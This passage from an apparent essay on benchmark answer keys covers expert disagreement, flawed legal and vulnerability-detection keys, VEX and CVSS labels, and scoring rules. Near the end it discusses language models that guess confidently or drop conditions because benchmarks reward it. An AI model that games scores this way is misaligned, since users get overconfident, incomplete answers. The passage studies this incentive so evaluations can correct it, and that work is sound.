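This gives a 58% probability that the specialist is right, so her answer narrowly outweighs those of her two colleagues. If the commercial lawyers always miss the same exceptions, the second one's "holds" adds no information, and the probability rises to 73%.

*Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) describes a statistical method that keeps the uncertainty visible instead of choosing one label. In the case study, dermatologists ranked possible skin conditions from photographs. For each image, a program generates many sets of probabilities for the conditions, all consistent with the rankings, and counts how often the same condition is the most probable. In a simple version with two labels and no prior preference between them, a 2–1 vote makes the majority label more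 probable in 69% of the sets. If the builder trusts the experts enough to count each vote three times, the figure is 83%.

Stutz and colleagues found substantial uncertainty in a large part of the dataset. The usual way of combining the annotators' rankings severely overestimated AI systems' performance. The corrected scores varied by several percentage points depending on how much the builder trusted the annotators, and a score against a single settled key does not show this variation.

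An uncertain key can also give a competent expert a low score. If 55% of dermatologists would choose a diagnosis and the key records it as correct, another dermatologist from the same group has only a 55% chance of matching it, compared with 50% for a random guess between two options. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues more generally that experts and random labellers may score the same when certainty in the key is low.

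More annotators, better training or discussion can reduce careless errors, but they can't add information missing from a photograph. Stutz and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't easily separate these two sources of uncertainty because it uses only the experts' answers.

### What discussion found in eye photographs

The best-known comparison of voting with discussion comes from research on diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), three retina specialists independently graded 1,958 photographs on a five-point scale, then reviewed every image they had disagreed on, partly in live sessions, until they reached a consensus.

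If we treat the final consensus as correct, each specialist working alone detected between 74.4% and 82.1% of the cases graded moderate or worse. A majority vote would have detected 88.1%, and the specialists identified the other 11.9% only through discussion. Each specialist wrongly flagged only about 1% of the milder images. When experts' mistakes are mostly oversights, as they were here, a case flagged by only one expert is worth reviewing again even if the majority disagrees.

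Krause and colleagues also compared the consensus with the majority vote of three general ophthalmologists and had a specialist classify the 193 differences. The most common cause, at 36%, was a missed microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel. Another 20% came from image artefacts, such as dust on the lens, and 16% from uncertainty about whether a spot was a microaneurysm or a haemorrhage.

Discussion also showed that the specialists were using different definitions. For a related condition, some had been counting fatty deposits within two disc diameters of the centre of the retina, but the protocol's limit was one. The boundaries between grades were also unclear in places, and many disagreements disappeared once the specialists agreed on more precise definitions. By the end, all three said they were being more precise than doctors usually are in everyday practice.

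This is good evidence that voting loses real findings, but it doesn't show how often the consensus was wrong. The specialists reviewed only the images they had disagreed on, so any finding all three had missed stayed out of the key. The 88.1% also comes from comparing the specialists' votes with their own later consensus, not with a more accurate test such as a three-dimensional scan.

Live discussion can also put pressure on a lone expert, especially a junior one. The Delphi method reduces this pressure by removing names, but it works well only if participants see each other's reasons. If the specialist learns only that two colleagues disagree with her, she may assume she made a mistake. Even so, the law students who marked up EU legislation found most of their missed exceptions without seeing any reasons.

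### Arbiters and certainty

Legal datasets often rely on a senior arbiter. *Annotators-in-the-loop* (Zanoli, Barbini and colleagues, 2023) describes it as widely accepted for a small group to label the same text and a more expert annotator to resolve the differences. This is quicker than discussion, but it replaces three people's blind spots with one person's. A senior commercial litigator might overrule the agency specialist without consulting Rule 4.

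Zanoli and colleagues tried negotiation instead. Nine Italian law professionals divided 50 court judgments into parts such as the parties' claims, the court's reasoning and its decision. They revised the guidelines together in three meetings, but each chose their own labels. In a survey afterwards, all but one respondent said the meetings had helped them understand the task, and certainty had risen slightly.

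The meetings changed few labels, though. On average, annotators kept 96% of their marked segments from one snapshot of the data to the next. Agreement was 0.64 for the main sections and 0.48 for finer divisions, on a scale like kappa's, but the researchers had no baseline for comparison. They deliberately kept the remaining disagreements. The study supports negotiating guidelines, but the researchers didn't weight labels by the annotators' certainty, so it can't show whether doing so produces a better key.

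Weighting votes in proportion to certainty seems a poor way to find exceptions, because people who have never heard of an exception have no reason to feel unsure. If both commercial lawyers are 90% sure that the claim holds, "holds" gets 1.8 votes, while the specialist's opposing vote counts for at most 1.

For claims that a written source can settle, a simpler rule would probably work better than any of the six procedures alone. Whenever even one expert marks an exception and cites a source, someone reads the source, regardless of the size of the majority. In the example with 100 claims, this means checking 10 disputed items.

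### What legal datasets report

Published legal datasets rarely give enough detail to show whether anyone did this. *I beg to differ* (Braun, 2023) found that none of the legal datasets it analysed kept any trace of disagreement. The papers introducing them often barely described how the team turned the original labels into a "gold standard".

*Deciphering disagreement in the annotation of EU legislation* gives agreement figures from Braun's review of 29 publications. The averages were 0.76 for Cohen's kappa, 0.675 for Fleiss' kappa and 0.677 for Krippendorff's alpha. No alpha was higher than 0.78. By Krippendorff's rule of thumb, an alpha of 0.8 is reliable and 0.67 is enough only for tentative conclusions, so the average alpha just reached the lower standard. The publications used different measures, so the three averages may describe different datasets.

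Often, the only explanation of the labelling was that a legal expert had done it. The eviction database is much easier to judge because its rates of disagreement are published. But someone still has to check the answers against the law to find out whether they are right.

### The omissions in LaborBench

LaborBench is a benchmark on unemployment insurance, the payments that US states make to people who lose their jobs. *AI for Statutory Simplification* (Hariri and Ho, 2025) built it from tables that attorneys at the US Department of Labor compile to show how state laws differ. About half a dozen attorneys spend roughly six months compiling the tables, which fill 200 pages. Few benchmark builders could put this much expert labour into a key.

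Hariri and Ho wrote roughly 3,700 questions and answers from the 2023 edition, which has 86 tables. They also wrote yes/no questions from 20 of the tables. One of these tables lists only the states that define "employer" differently from federal law. They turned it into a question about every state, and the answer for any state missing from the table was "no". This is the closed-world assumption again, so any state the attorneys overlooked gets a wrong answer. When a table entry had a footnote, they moved the footnote into a separate metadata field, so the answer lost its qualification.

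In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested three legal research tools on 1,647 of the yes/no questions. Two were commercial products, Lexis+ AI and Westlaw AI. The third, STARA (the Statutory Research Assistant), splits a state's code into provisions and adds the definitions and cross-references that each one relies on. A language model then decides which provisions are relevant. STARA agreed with the key on 83% of the questions, Lexis+ AI on 64%, and Westlaw AI on 58%.

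STARA had answered "yes" to 181 questions where the key said "no". Because it cited a provision each time, the researchers could check every one:

| Result of the check | Questions |
|---|---|
| The attorneys had missed a valid provision | 135 |
| STARA had misread or misclassified a provision | 44 |
| STARA had cited the wrong state's law | 2 |

Counting the 135 as correct raised STARA's accuracy to 92%. If the researchers read the provisions correctly, at least 8% of the key's answers were wrong. All 135 errors were in entries marked "no". "No" entries made up between 50% and 60% of the key, judging by the paper's figures, so roughly one in six or seven of them was wrong.

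One group of omissions concerned self-employment assistance, which lets unemployed people keep their benefits while starting a business. The attorneys listed 10 states. STARA found nine of these and five more. Of the five, Maryland and Vermont had active programmes, California and Washington had laws authorising one, and Minnesota had an equivalent programme under another name.

The largest group concerned waivers, which let people keep benefits that the state overpaid. For California, the attorneys had listed only financial hardship as a ground for a waiver. The statute also allows one if the recipient wasn't at fault and repayment would be unfair, or if the employer pressured them into the claim. A key that omits these grounds would penalise a system for telling a Californian about a way to avoid repayment.

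Afane and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gaps. Keyword searches miss some provisions because states use different words for the same idea, and other provisions are in definitions or cross-references. The attorneys' tables lack citations to the underlying law, so a user can't easily check an entry.

### How far to trust the corrected score

The finding that the key has many omissions is more reliable than the 92% figure. Some of the researchers helped build STARA, and their team also decided which of its disputed answers were right. They published examples of the statutory text, which helps, but lawyers with no connection to the tool should repeat the check.

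Rechecking only STARA's apparent errors also favours STARA, because it can raise the score but can't lower it. If STARA and the attorneys both missed a provision, the item still counts as correct.

We can roughly estimate how many provisions both STARA and the attorneys missed. STARA found 87% of the provisions that the attorneys had listed. If it was equally good at finding the ones they had missed, the 135 it found would be 87% of about 155, leaving about 20 that neither found. The real number is probably higher, because unusual wording makes a provision harder for both to find. It would be better to recheck a random sample of the items on which STARA and the key agreed. If a sample of 100 contained no errors, the researchers could be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of all such items were wrong.

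The researchers also didn't rescore the commercial tools. They sampled disputed "yes" answers on three topics and found that the attorneys had missed a valid provision in 7 of 9 cases for STARA, 3 of 8 for Lexis+ AI and 5 of 47 for Westlaw AI. The rest of the commercial tools' disputed answers were too numerous or too long to check. Correcting just the 135 known errors for every tool could raise or lower a tool's accuracy by up to 8 points, depending on its answers to those questions. STARA would almost certainly still lead, but its 92% isn't comparable with the others' 64% and 58%.

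Some corrections also depend on how to count an exception. One question is whether a state accepts people who are looking only for part-time work. Colorado does if they have medical evidence that they can't work full-time, and Afane and colleagues count this as a valid "yes". Another is whether a state waives repayment when its own agency caused the overpayment. Utah's agency can't recover its legal fees in that case but can still demand the money, and Afane and colleagues count this as "no". Both decisions are reasonable, but a claimant given only the "yes" or "no" wouldn't learn about the condition.

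Michigan's code still contains a method of calculating benefits that applies only to benefit years beginning before October 2000. The researchers marked STARA wrong for answering that Michigan uses this method, although the question didn't specify whether expired rules count. The attorneys' key also included regulations and official interpretations, but STARA searched only statutes, so it missed some part-time work rules in Utah, Oregon and Nevada.

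### Services that disagree about precedent

A builder who checks a key against case law also needs to know whether each case still stands. Lawyers check this with commercial services called citators, which label later decisions that overrule, criticise or limit an earlier one. In a 2018 study, Paul Hellyer examined 357 pairs of cases in which at least one of three citators had labelled the later decision's treatment of the earlier one as negative. According to beSpacific's *Is it a “Good” Case?*, all three gave a negative label in only 53 pairs, or 15%.

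That figure understates how consistent the services are overall, because the sample leaves out every case that none of them flagged. But the flagged cases are the ones a lawyer most needs to know about. Hellyer concluded that Shepard's and KeyCite had each missed or mislabelled about a third of the negative treatments, and BCite more than two-thirds. Reviewing the study in *Is it a “Good” Case?*, Niedringhaus (2019) points out that one such error can lead to others. A builder who relies on a single citator will copy its mistakes into the key, and two builders using different citators could produce different keys from the same cases.

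Demir and Canbaz (2026) turned Hellyer's data into a benchmark in *Validate Your Authority*. They removed the pairs on which he thought reasonable experts could disagree, leaving 329, and found the full text of the later decision for 239. They used Hellyer's correction wherever he had corrected a citator's label. For the 46 pairs where he had accepted several labels, such as "criticized" and "questioned", they accepted any of them.

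Accepting several labels is a good way to avoid penalising a defensible answer. However, the benchmark leaves out ambiguous pairs, so it can't test whether a system recognises an unsettled precedent. The key also still depends on one expert's judgement. The best scores were 79.1% with five broad categories and 67.7% with 16 narrow ones. The models tested are now old, and the labels are so unevenly distributed that a system could score 65% on the broad categories by always answering "limited or distinguished".

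### Court outcomes as an answer key

Replacing fallible annotators with court decisions still leaves some labels unknown, because a decision often depends on what the parties did. If they settle, nobody knows how the court would have ruled, and if the loser doesn't appeal, nobody knows whether a higher court would have agreed. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer (2025), in *Perils of Label Indeterminacy*, call this "label indeterminacy". Some labels are unknowable, and every way of filling them in relies on an assumption that nobody can verify. In their medical example, doctors withdraw life support and the patient dies, so no one can find out whether the patient would have recovered.

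*Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2025) applies the idea to fair-trial cases at the European Court of Human Rights. The court's seven-judge Chambers decide most cases, but a few go to the 17-judge Grand Chamber, which can reach a different result. Steging and Zbiegień treated only the Grand Chamber's decisions as certain and trained models with nine ways of handling the Chamber cases, including keeping the Chamber's ruling, leaving those cases out, using the share of judges who found a violation, and keeping only unanimous decisions.

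For one case, the models' average prediction of a violation was 0.93 when a single judge's vote was enough to label a training case a violation, and 0.02 when they were trained only on unanimous Chamber decisions. The choice of key also affected which method looked best. Models trained on the Chamber's rulings did better than models trained only on Grand Chamber cases when tested on Chamber cases, but worse when tested on Grand Chamber cases.

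These results illustrate the problem but don't measure its size. The test set had only 34 Grand Chamber cases, the results varied a lot between training runs, and none of the models predicted well. Weak models trained on different data may disagree for reasons unrelated to the law.

Benchmark builders can avoid much of this problem by asking a narrower question. "Did the state violate the right to a fair trial?" may have no certain answer if the case never reached the Grand Chamber. "Did the Chamber find a violation in its judgment of this date?" has a certain answer, which stays correct even if the judgment is later reversed. But the narrower question tests knowledge of what a court decided, so builders shouldn't present it as a test of whether the court was right.

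### What a benchmark should publish

Even a key written by specialist attorneys can contain many errors, so users need to be able to check it. The builder should publish the individual labels and reasons that Plank asks for, along with the source, the date of the law or evidence, and how the team settled any conflict.

Here is what an entry could look like for one of the LaborBench corrections:

| Field | Entry |
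|---|---|
| Question | Does Minnesota have a self-employment assistance programme? |
| Place and date | Minnesota, law covered by the 2023 tables |
| Original answers | Labor Department attorneys: not listed. STARA: yes |
| Reason for "yes" | The state's CLIMB programme lets people draw benefits while training as entrepreneurs |
| Source | Minnesota Statutes, section 116L.17, subdivision 11 |
| Settled answer | Yes, if equivalent programmes under another name count |
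| Still to check | The researchers cite the 2024 statutes, so confirm that the provision applied in 2023 |
| History | Changed from "no" to "yes" in 2026 |

The condition in the settled answer matters because someone who counts only programmes with the official name could defend the original "no". That person can see from the entry where they disagree.

Builders also need a way to find and correct errors after release. *Towards Reliable Dermatology Evaluation Benchmarks* (Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues, 2023) describes one for six sets of skin images. An algorithm picks out possible errors, several dermatologists check them, and a stopping rule determines when they have checked enough. Builders of a legal benchmark could use the same process to check answers where several strong AI systems disagree with the key, a random sample of the rest, and any answers that users report as wrong.

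Each correction should produce a new numbered version of the key. If the builder also keeps every system's original answers, they can easily rescore all the systems against the new version, so that each correction applies to every system.

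## Whether more context settles the label: evidence from software security

Most approaches so far assume that a partial truth becomes plainly true or false once someone records the missing facts. The studies of HealthBench and of the two human-rights lawyers didn't test this directly. Software security allows a better test, because researchers can read the whole program around a disputed piece of code and often run it.

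### Judging a function without its program

A function is a named piece of code that other parts of a program, its callers, use to do a particular job. Researchers who build automatic detectors of security flaws usually give the detector a single function and ask whether that function is vulnerable. In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) found that 88% of 81 papers from leading conferences and journals defined the task this way.

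One of their examples is a function that divides by a number it receives from its caller. The program crashes if a caller passes zero, but nothing goes wrong if every caller rules out zero first. The function's code is the same in both cases, so calling it "vulnerable" is only partly true.

Two of the researchers spent more than 150 hours checking 300 functions labelled vulnerable, 100 from each of three popular datasets. Only 151 were the source of a security flaw. Many of the others had the label because a security fix had changed them, sometimes only to tidy the code. To judge each of the 151, the researchers needed information from outside the function, usually about another function or the values that callers pass in. They also checked 90 functions labelled secure, and for 82 they could describe a program in which the function would be vulnerable.

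The finding about the 151 functions is solid because the two researchers judged the need for context separately and agreed 98% of the time. The figure of 82 is less reliable because they invented the surrounding programs, and a programmer might object that nobody should use the function that way.

Detectors score well on these datasets anyway. Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier on word counts, ignoring the order and structure of the code. It reached an F1 of 0.86 on one dataset, where the best published detector had 0.96, and 0.62 against 0.68 on another. On the third it scored only 0.11 against 0.48, so word counts alone don't work well on every dataset. The experiment shows that a high score is possible without finding any flaws, though it doesn't prove that the published detectors rely on word patterns.

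Some benchmarks make shortcuts harder by pairing each flawed function with its repaired version. A system sees the two separately and gets credit only if it flags the first and clears the second. In *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) tested seven models on six sets of pairs, and none got more than about a quarter of the pairs right on any set. On the largest set, GPT-5.2 flagged both versions in 82% of pairs and got only 11% right. Its ordinary F1 was 0.67, the highest of the seven, but a program that flags every function also scores 0.67.

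Newer models may do better, but the problem with the F1 score remains. The pairs also leave out the rest of the program, so a low score could reflect missing context as well as a lack of skill.

### Adding the repository, then running the code

Lira, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) supplied some of that context in *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages*, giving four small models a function alone, with its callers, or with the functions it calls. The extra code didn't consistently help, and GPT-4.1 Mini's accuracy fell from 74% to 54% when it was also given the called functions.

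Every function in the test was vulnerable, so this result doesn't show that context is unhelpful. A system that always answers "vulnerable" would score 100%, and one that became more careful about raising false alarms could lower its score but not raise it. The experiment would need safe functions to show whether the context helped.

Other recent benchmarks supply all the code in a project's repository. *DREA* (2026) introduces RepoPairBench, which pairs real flaws in Python projects with their fixes and also grades whether the system's explanation matches the documented flaw, so a correct answer of "vulnerable" with the wrong reason doesn't count as a full success.

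The bigger change is to test claims by running the program. *CyberGym* (2025) uses 1,507 real flaws from 188 projects. Its successor, *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), has 920 tasks in which an AI agent must find a flaw, produce an input that triggers it, and repair it. The median project has 1,811 files and about 613,000 lines of code. *CyberGym-E2E* supplies containers, which package software with everything it needs to run, so others can repeat each grading step under the same conditions.

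A successful demonstration settles the label "vulnerable" for that version and set-up, regardless of how a reader judged the code. A failed attempt settles much less, because the code may still have a flaw that nobody has managed to trigger. Risse and colleagues point out that testers can be certain that a flaw is present but cannot, in practice, be certain that there are none.

Builders can partly avoid this by planting the flaws themselves, as in *CWE-bench* (2026), which has 250 auditing and repair tasks in real repositories. But a real project may also contain flaws that nobody planted, and if the answer key lists only the planted ones, finding the others would count as a false alarm.

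*CWE-bench* also gives agents a threat model, a description of who might attack the software and what they can already do. The code often doesn't contain this information. For example, letting administrators read every user's files is a flaw only if the organisation doesn't mean to trust them.

Even the full program may not show which function should get the label. Lira and colleagues describe a case in which one function reports success while returning an empty result, and another uses the result without checking it. Each function is defensible by itself, and a programmer could fix the problem in either. When a fix could go in a function or its caller, Risse and colleagues labelled only the function. That is a reasonable convention, but another team could choose differently after reading the same code.

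### VEX, a conditional label already in use

Most software products include libraries written by other people. When someone discloses a flaw in a library, customers want to know whether it affects their product. Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) is a format in which vendors can answer for each product and version. According to CISA's *VEX Status Justification* (2022), from the US government's cybersecurity agency, each answer has one of four statuses: not affected, affected, fixed or under investigation. A "not affected" entry can also carry a coded reason:

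| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Component_not_present | The product doesn't contain the flawed component |
| Vulnerable_code_not_present | It contains the component, but not the flawed code |
| Vulnerable_code_not_in_execute_path | The flawed code is there, but the product never runs it |
| Vulnerable_code_cannot_be_controlled_by_adversary | The code runs, but an attacker can't influence it in the way the flaw requires |
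| Inline_mitigations_already_exist | Built-in protections stop anyone from exploiting the flaw |

Heartbleed, the OpenSSL flaw that depends on the version and the "heartbeat" feature, shows how the statuses work. Suppose three vendors use OpenSSL in these invented products:

| Product | What the vendor knows | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Mail server 3.1 | Flawed version, heartbeat included | Affected |
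| Mail server 3.2 | Repaired version | Fixed |
| Payment terminal 2.0 | Flawed version, heartbeat left out | Not affected: Vulnerable_code_not_present |
| Door lock 1.4 | Nobody has checked the build yet | Under investigation |

Mail server 3.1 and the payment terminal contain the same version of the same library but correctly get opposite labels. The claim "Products with this version of OpenSSL are exposed to Heartbleed" therefore holds only with exceptions, and each product's recorded build determines whether it is exposed. The status "under investigation" serves as the "unknown" value that an answer key with written conditions needs.

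Some codes are more open to dispute than others. An engineer can inspect a build to see whether the flawed code is there, but deciding that no attacker could influence the code takes a judgement about everything an attacker might try. According to Docker's *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)*, the company applies the "not in execute path" code to its own container images when their runtime configuration doesn't call the flawed code. A customer who changes the configuration may make that label false, so the configuration belongs in the context fields.

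VEX statements are also only assertions by whoever issues them. CISA's *When to Issue a VEX* (2023) describes issuing one as a business decision for most suppliers. A benchmark builder therefore can't record "not affected" when a product has no statement about a flaw, just as a state's absence from the LaborBench tables didn't mean it had no such law.

Tools that generate VEX reports give very different results. Churakova, Ekstedt and Schmid (2025), in *Vexed by VEX Tools*, ran seven of them on the same 48 containers. The number of flaws reported ranged from 191 to 18,680. The two tools that agreed most shared 69% of the findings that either reported, and several pairs shared almost nothing. Agreement was most closely linked to which databases the tools consulted.

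This shows that the tools are an unreliable way to find the true status, not that the status is a matter of opinion. *Vulnerability-Affected Versions Identification* (2025) warns that public vulnerability databases are also often incomplete or wrong about which versions a flaw affects. A builder who copies one tool's output into an answer key will copy these errors too, much as a builder relying on a single legal citator would.

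### How severe is the flaw?

Once a company knows that a flaw affects its product, it has to decide how serious the flaw is. The usual measure is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). An assessor answers eight questions, such as whether an attack works only if a user does something, and a formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 count as "high", and anything above that is "critical".

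In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) asked 196 people who use CVSS at work to score four flaws each. One flaw let an attacker leave harmful code on a web page, where it would run for anyone who visited. When asked whether this required user interaction, 58% said yes. Users split about 60–40 on whether a flaw affected anything beyond the component containing it, and did so for every flaw on which Wunder and colleagues compared their answers.

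Nine months later, 59 of the participants rescored two of the flaws they had scored before, and 68% of them changed at least one severity rating. Going by the counts for each flaw, 51 of the 118 repeated ratings (43%) changed level.

Missing context probably isn't the main cause of the disagreement, because Wunder and colleagues chose the questions that depend least on the details of a particular system. They also picked questions that experts had called troublesome, so disagreement on a typical question may be lower.

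About 30% of the participants had never read the official guidance, which counts visiting the page as user interaction. If assessors followed it, some of the disagreement could disappear without anyone learning a new fact about the case.

In other cases, context does explain the difference. Zhang, Massacci and Zhang (2026), in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities*, compared scores from the US National Vulnerability Database with those from the vendors and other organisations that catalogue flaws. For 73% of these organisations, the typical entry differed from the database's on at least one of the eight answers. One of the eight causes they identified is that "divergence is not an error". For instance, the same flaw may be harder to exploit on one version of Linux because that version switches on a protection by default that another leaves off.

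But context didn't remove every difference. For one flaw in software that runs containers, the national database and three Linux vendors gave three different sets of answers. Two analysts who had reproduced the attack then gave a fourth, because they thought the attack required more privileges than the others had assumed.

Zhang and colleagues also report much better agreement after January 2025, with the share of organisations that typically differ from the database falling from 48% to 16%. These figures count a flaw scored only by the submitting organisation as agreement, which is why the starting figure is below 73%. Some of the improvement may therefore be due only to fewer flaws getting a second score. Second scores are now rarer still, because the agency that runs the database has stopped routinely adding its own, according to Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog,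 will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026).

A benchmark that uses CVSS scores as its answer key should at least name who assigned each score. Even when a flaw has no definite severity, there is a definite answer to how a particular assessor, such as Red Hat, scored it.

### Who is asking, and what they can afford to lose

The basic CVSS score deliberately leaves out the date and the user's circumstances, although both affect how urgently someone should act. Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging library, has the maximum score of 10. CrowdSec, a company that sells data on attacks, gives it 3 on its own 10-point scale in *How to prioritise CVEs by real exploitation, beyond CVSS, EPSS and KEV* (2026), because most of those still probing for it are unlikely to be serious attackers. The lower score doesn't make Log4Shell safe for someone who still runs the flawed version. But companies can't fix every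 flaw at once. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that more than 100,000 new flaws had been disclosed that year by November.

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) brings the user's circumstances into the decision. CISA and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute created it in 2019, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Releases Decision Tree Model to Help Companies Prioritize Vulnerability Patching*. It replaces the score with a decision tree. In the version that CISA (2022) released, an organisation answers five questions:

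- Are attackers already exploiting the flaw?
- How much control would it give them?
- Can they automate the attack?
- How much does the organisation's essential work depend on the software?
- How badly could an attack harm the public?

The answers lead to one of four outcomes. "Track" and "Track*" mean fixing the flaw in the normal update cycle, with closer monitoring for "Track*". "Attend" means fixing it sooner, and "Act" means fixing it as soon as possible.

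The first three answers can be the same for everyone, but the last two depend on the organisation using the software. If a hospital uses it to run its intensive care unit and a shop uses it to display opening hours, the same flaw could lead to "Act" for the hospital and a lower priority for the shop. Organisations with different jobs can also use different trees. CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?* describes a tree for groups that coordinate the response to flaws, and its options include declining to act on a report.

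Once the tree and all five answers are on record, the outcome is definite. But the tree contains a value judgement about which combinations of danger and disruption justify dropping other work. A hospital could accept every fact in its entry and still reject the outcome, for example because installing the fix tonight would mean switching off equipment that patients need. More facts about the flaw wouldn't settle that disagreement.

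Routine security advice can depend on the threat in the same way. Developers often hear that they should set the "HTTPOnly" flag on cookies, the small files that keep users logged in. The flag makes some attacks harder, but leaving it off does no damage unless the site has another flaw. CVSS's rules give a severity of "none" when no damage occurs, yet only 7% of the participants who scored a missing flag in Wunder and colleagues' survey chose that level. One participant admitted picking an answer arbitrarily to force a low score, so an opinion about urgency determined an answer that was supposed to be factual.

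A builder can often separate the factual part of such a question from the value judgement:

| Question | What settles it |
|---|---|
| Does the flaw affect payment terminal 2.0? | The version, build and configuration |
| Which outcome does CISA's tree give for this hospital? | The tree and the five answers |
| Does a US federal agency have to fix the flaw within 72 hours? | The current directive, which CrowdSec says sets this limit for the highest-risk exploited flaws on publicly exposed systems |
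| Should the hospital install the fix tonight? | The facts, plus a decision about which risk to accept |

Only the last row needs more than a factual entry. Its key can list what a good answer should weigh, such as whether attackers are already using the flaw and what the hospital would have to switch off. It shouldn't record "yes" or "no" as a fact unless the hospital has already said which risks it will accept.

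## Scoring that does not reward confident oversimplification

Systems can score best on a benchmark by leaving conditions out, even when the answer key records every condition. This happened with ConditionalQA, although its scoring formula took conditions into account. Whether it happens depends on the arithmetic of the scoring rule.

### A rule that holds in 46 of 50 states

The Legal Services Corporation counted four states, excluding Washington, D.C., with "just cause" eviction statutes in 2021. Suppose, as a simplification, that the claim "A landlord can end a tenancy without giving a reason" is false in those four states and true in the other 46. A system that has learned only the usual rule labels the claim true wherever the tenant lives.

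If the key has one label for the whole country, based on the majority of states, the label is "true" and the flat "yes" earns full marks. If the builder asks about each state separately, the system is right on 46 of 50 and scores 0.92. If the builder instead averages the accuracy on the rule states (100%) and the accuracy on the exception states (0%), the same system scores 0.50, which is the expected score for random guessing.

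Evaluators can also ask the system for the probability that the rule holds in each case and grade its answers with the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the correct value, which is 1 if the rule holds and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

"yes" (100%) = (46 × 0² + 4 × 1²) / 50 = 0.08

"92% likely" = (46 × 0.08² + 4 × 0.92²) / 50 = 0.0736

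A system that names all four exceptions gives 100% in the rule states and 0% in the others, so it scores a perfect 0.

| Answer | Majority label | State by state | Rule and exception states averaged equally | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.0800 |
| "92% likely", whatever the state | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.0736 |
| "Yes", except in two of the four states | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.0400 |
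| "Yes", except in all four states | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The majority-label column applies only if the grader accepts a qualified "yes". Under exact matching, a system might lose the point for mentioning the exceptions.

A system is calibrated if the claims it calls 92% likely turn out to be true 92% of the time. Calibration is a real virtue, but here it improves the Brier score by only 0.0064. Naming the exceptions improves it by a further 0.0736, more than 11 times as much. If the rule holds in a share p of the states and a system gives the same probability q for all of them, then:

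Brier score = p × (1 − p) + (q − p)²

Calibration removes only the second term. The first term is the variance between states, which a system can reduce only by telling the states apart. A soft label can't distinguish this part of the spread from real disagreement.

A harsher rule doesn't change this. Under cross-entropy, where lower is better, a system that outputs "99% likely" for every state scores 0.54, one that outputs "92% likely" scores 0.40, and one that identifies the exceptions scores 0. The gap between the first two is wider than under the milder rule, but the system can close it by lowering its stated confidence, without learning which states have the exception. A tenant in one of those four states is no better off with "92% likely" than with "yes". The scoring therefore needs to award points for stating the conditions.

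Averaging rule states and exception states equally can penalize systems for giving accurate probabilities. A system that answers "92% likely" for every state, matching the true share, would get a Brier score of 0.43, while one that always answers "50% likely" would get a better score of 0.25. Equal averaging works better with right-or-wrong answers about named states.

The share of renters for whom the flat "yes" is wrong can also differ from the share of states where it is wrong. If the four exception states held a fifth of the country's renters, the answer would be wrong for one renter in five.

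### Penalising wrong answers

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that language models keep stating falsehoods partly because benchmarks reward guessing. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores 0, so guessing is always the better strategy. The researchers checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine worked this way. The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10 on which "I don't know" may still score below a fair response that contains falsehoods.

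An old remedy is to subtract a penalty, L, for each wrong answer and give 0 for abstaining. If a system has a probability p of being right, then:

expected score for answering = p − (1 − p) × L

This is above zero only if p is greater than L / (1 + L). A builder who wants answering to pay only above a chosen confidence t therefore sets:

L = t / (1 − t)

The break-even point is then L / (1 + L) = t. For example, a threshold of 75% requires a penalty of 3 (the 2025 paper misprints this as 2). The last column below applies each penalty to the flat "yes" on the eviction question, for a tenant chosen at random from a random state.

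| Confidence threshold | Penalty for an error | Expected score for a flat "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.92 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.84 |
| 75% | 3 | 0.68 |
| 90% | 9 | 0.20 |
| 95% | 19 | −0.60 |

Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state the threshold in the question's instructions. Different uses call for different penalties, and developers are unlikely to agree on one. If the instructions state the penalty, even an arbitrary one is fair, because a good system can adjust how often it abstains.

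Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried this on 4,326 short factual questions with four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a simple way to reduce errors, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers conflict. Without a stated penalty, this method lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a stated penalty of 1, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without this method, so they would have done better to answer "I don't know" every time. Newer models have since overtaken all four, but the incentive doesn't depend on how good the model is.

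### Why a penalty doesn't produce a narrower answer

Suppose a tenant asks whether her landlord can end her tenancy without a reason, and doesn't say where she lives. A flat "yes" has a positive expected score even at a 90% threshold. Raising the penalty to match a 95% threshold makes "I don't know" the better-scoring answer, but that is also unhelpful, because it leaves out both the usual rule and the exceptions.

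This also assumes that the grader marks the answer against the law of her own state. If the answer key lists the claim as "true" for the whole country, "yes" is never marked wrong, so no penalty has any effect.

The best response would be "Yes, unless you live in one of these four states." A grader with only three categories has to mark this correct, incorrect or an abstention. An abstention earns nothing. If any true statement counts as correct, "It depends on your state" also earns a full point, although it gives the tenant much less information. To reward the more specific answer, a score has to reflect how much an answer rules out.

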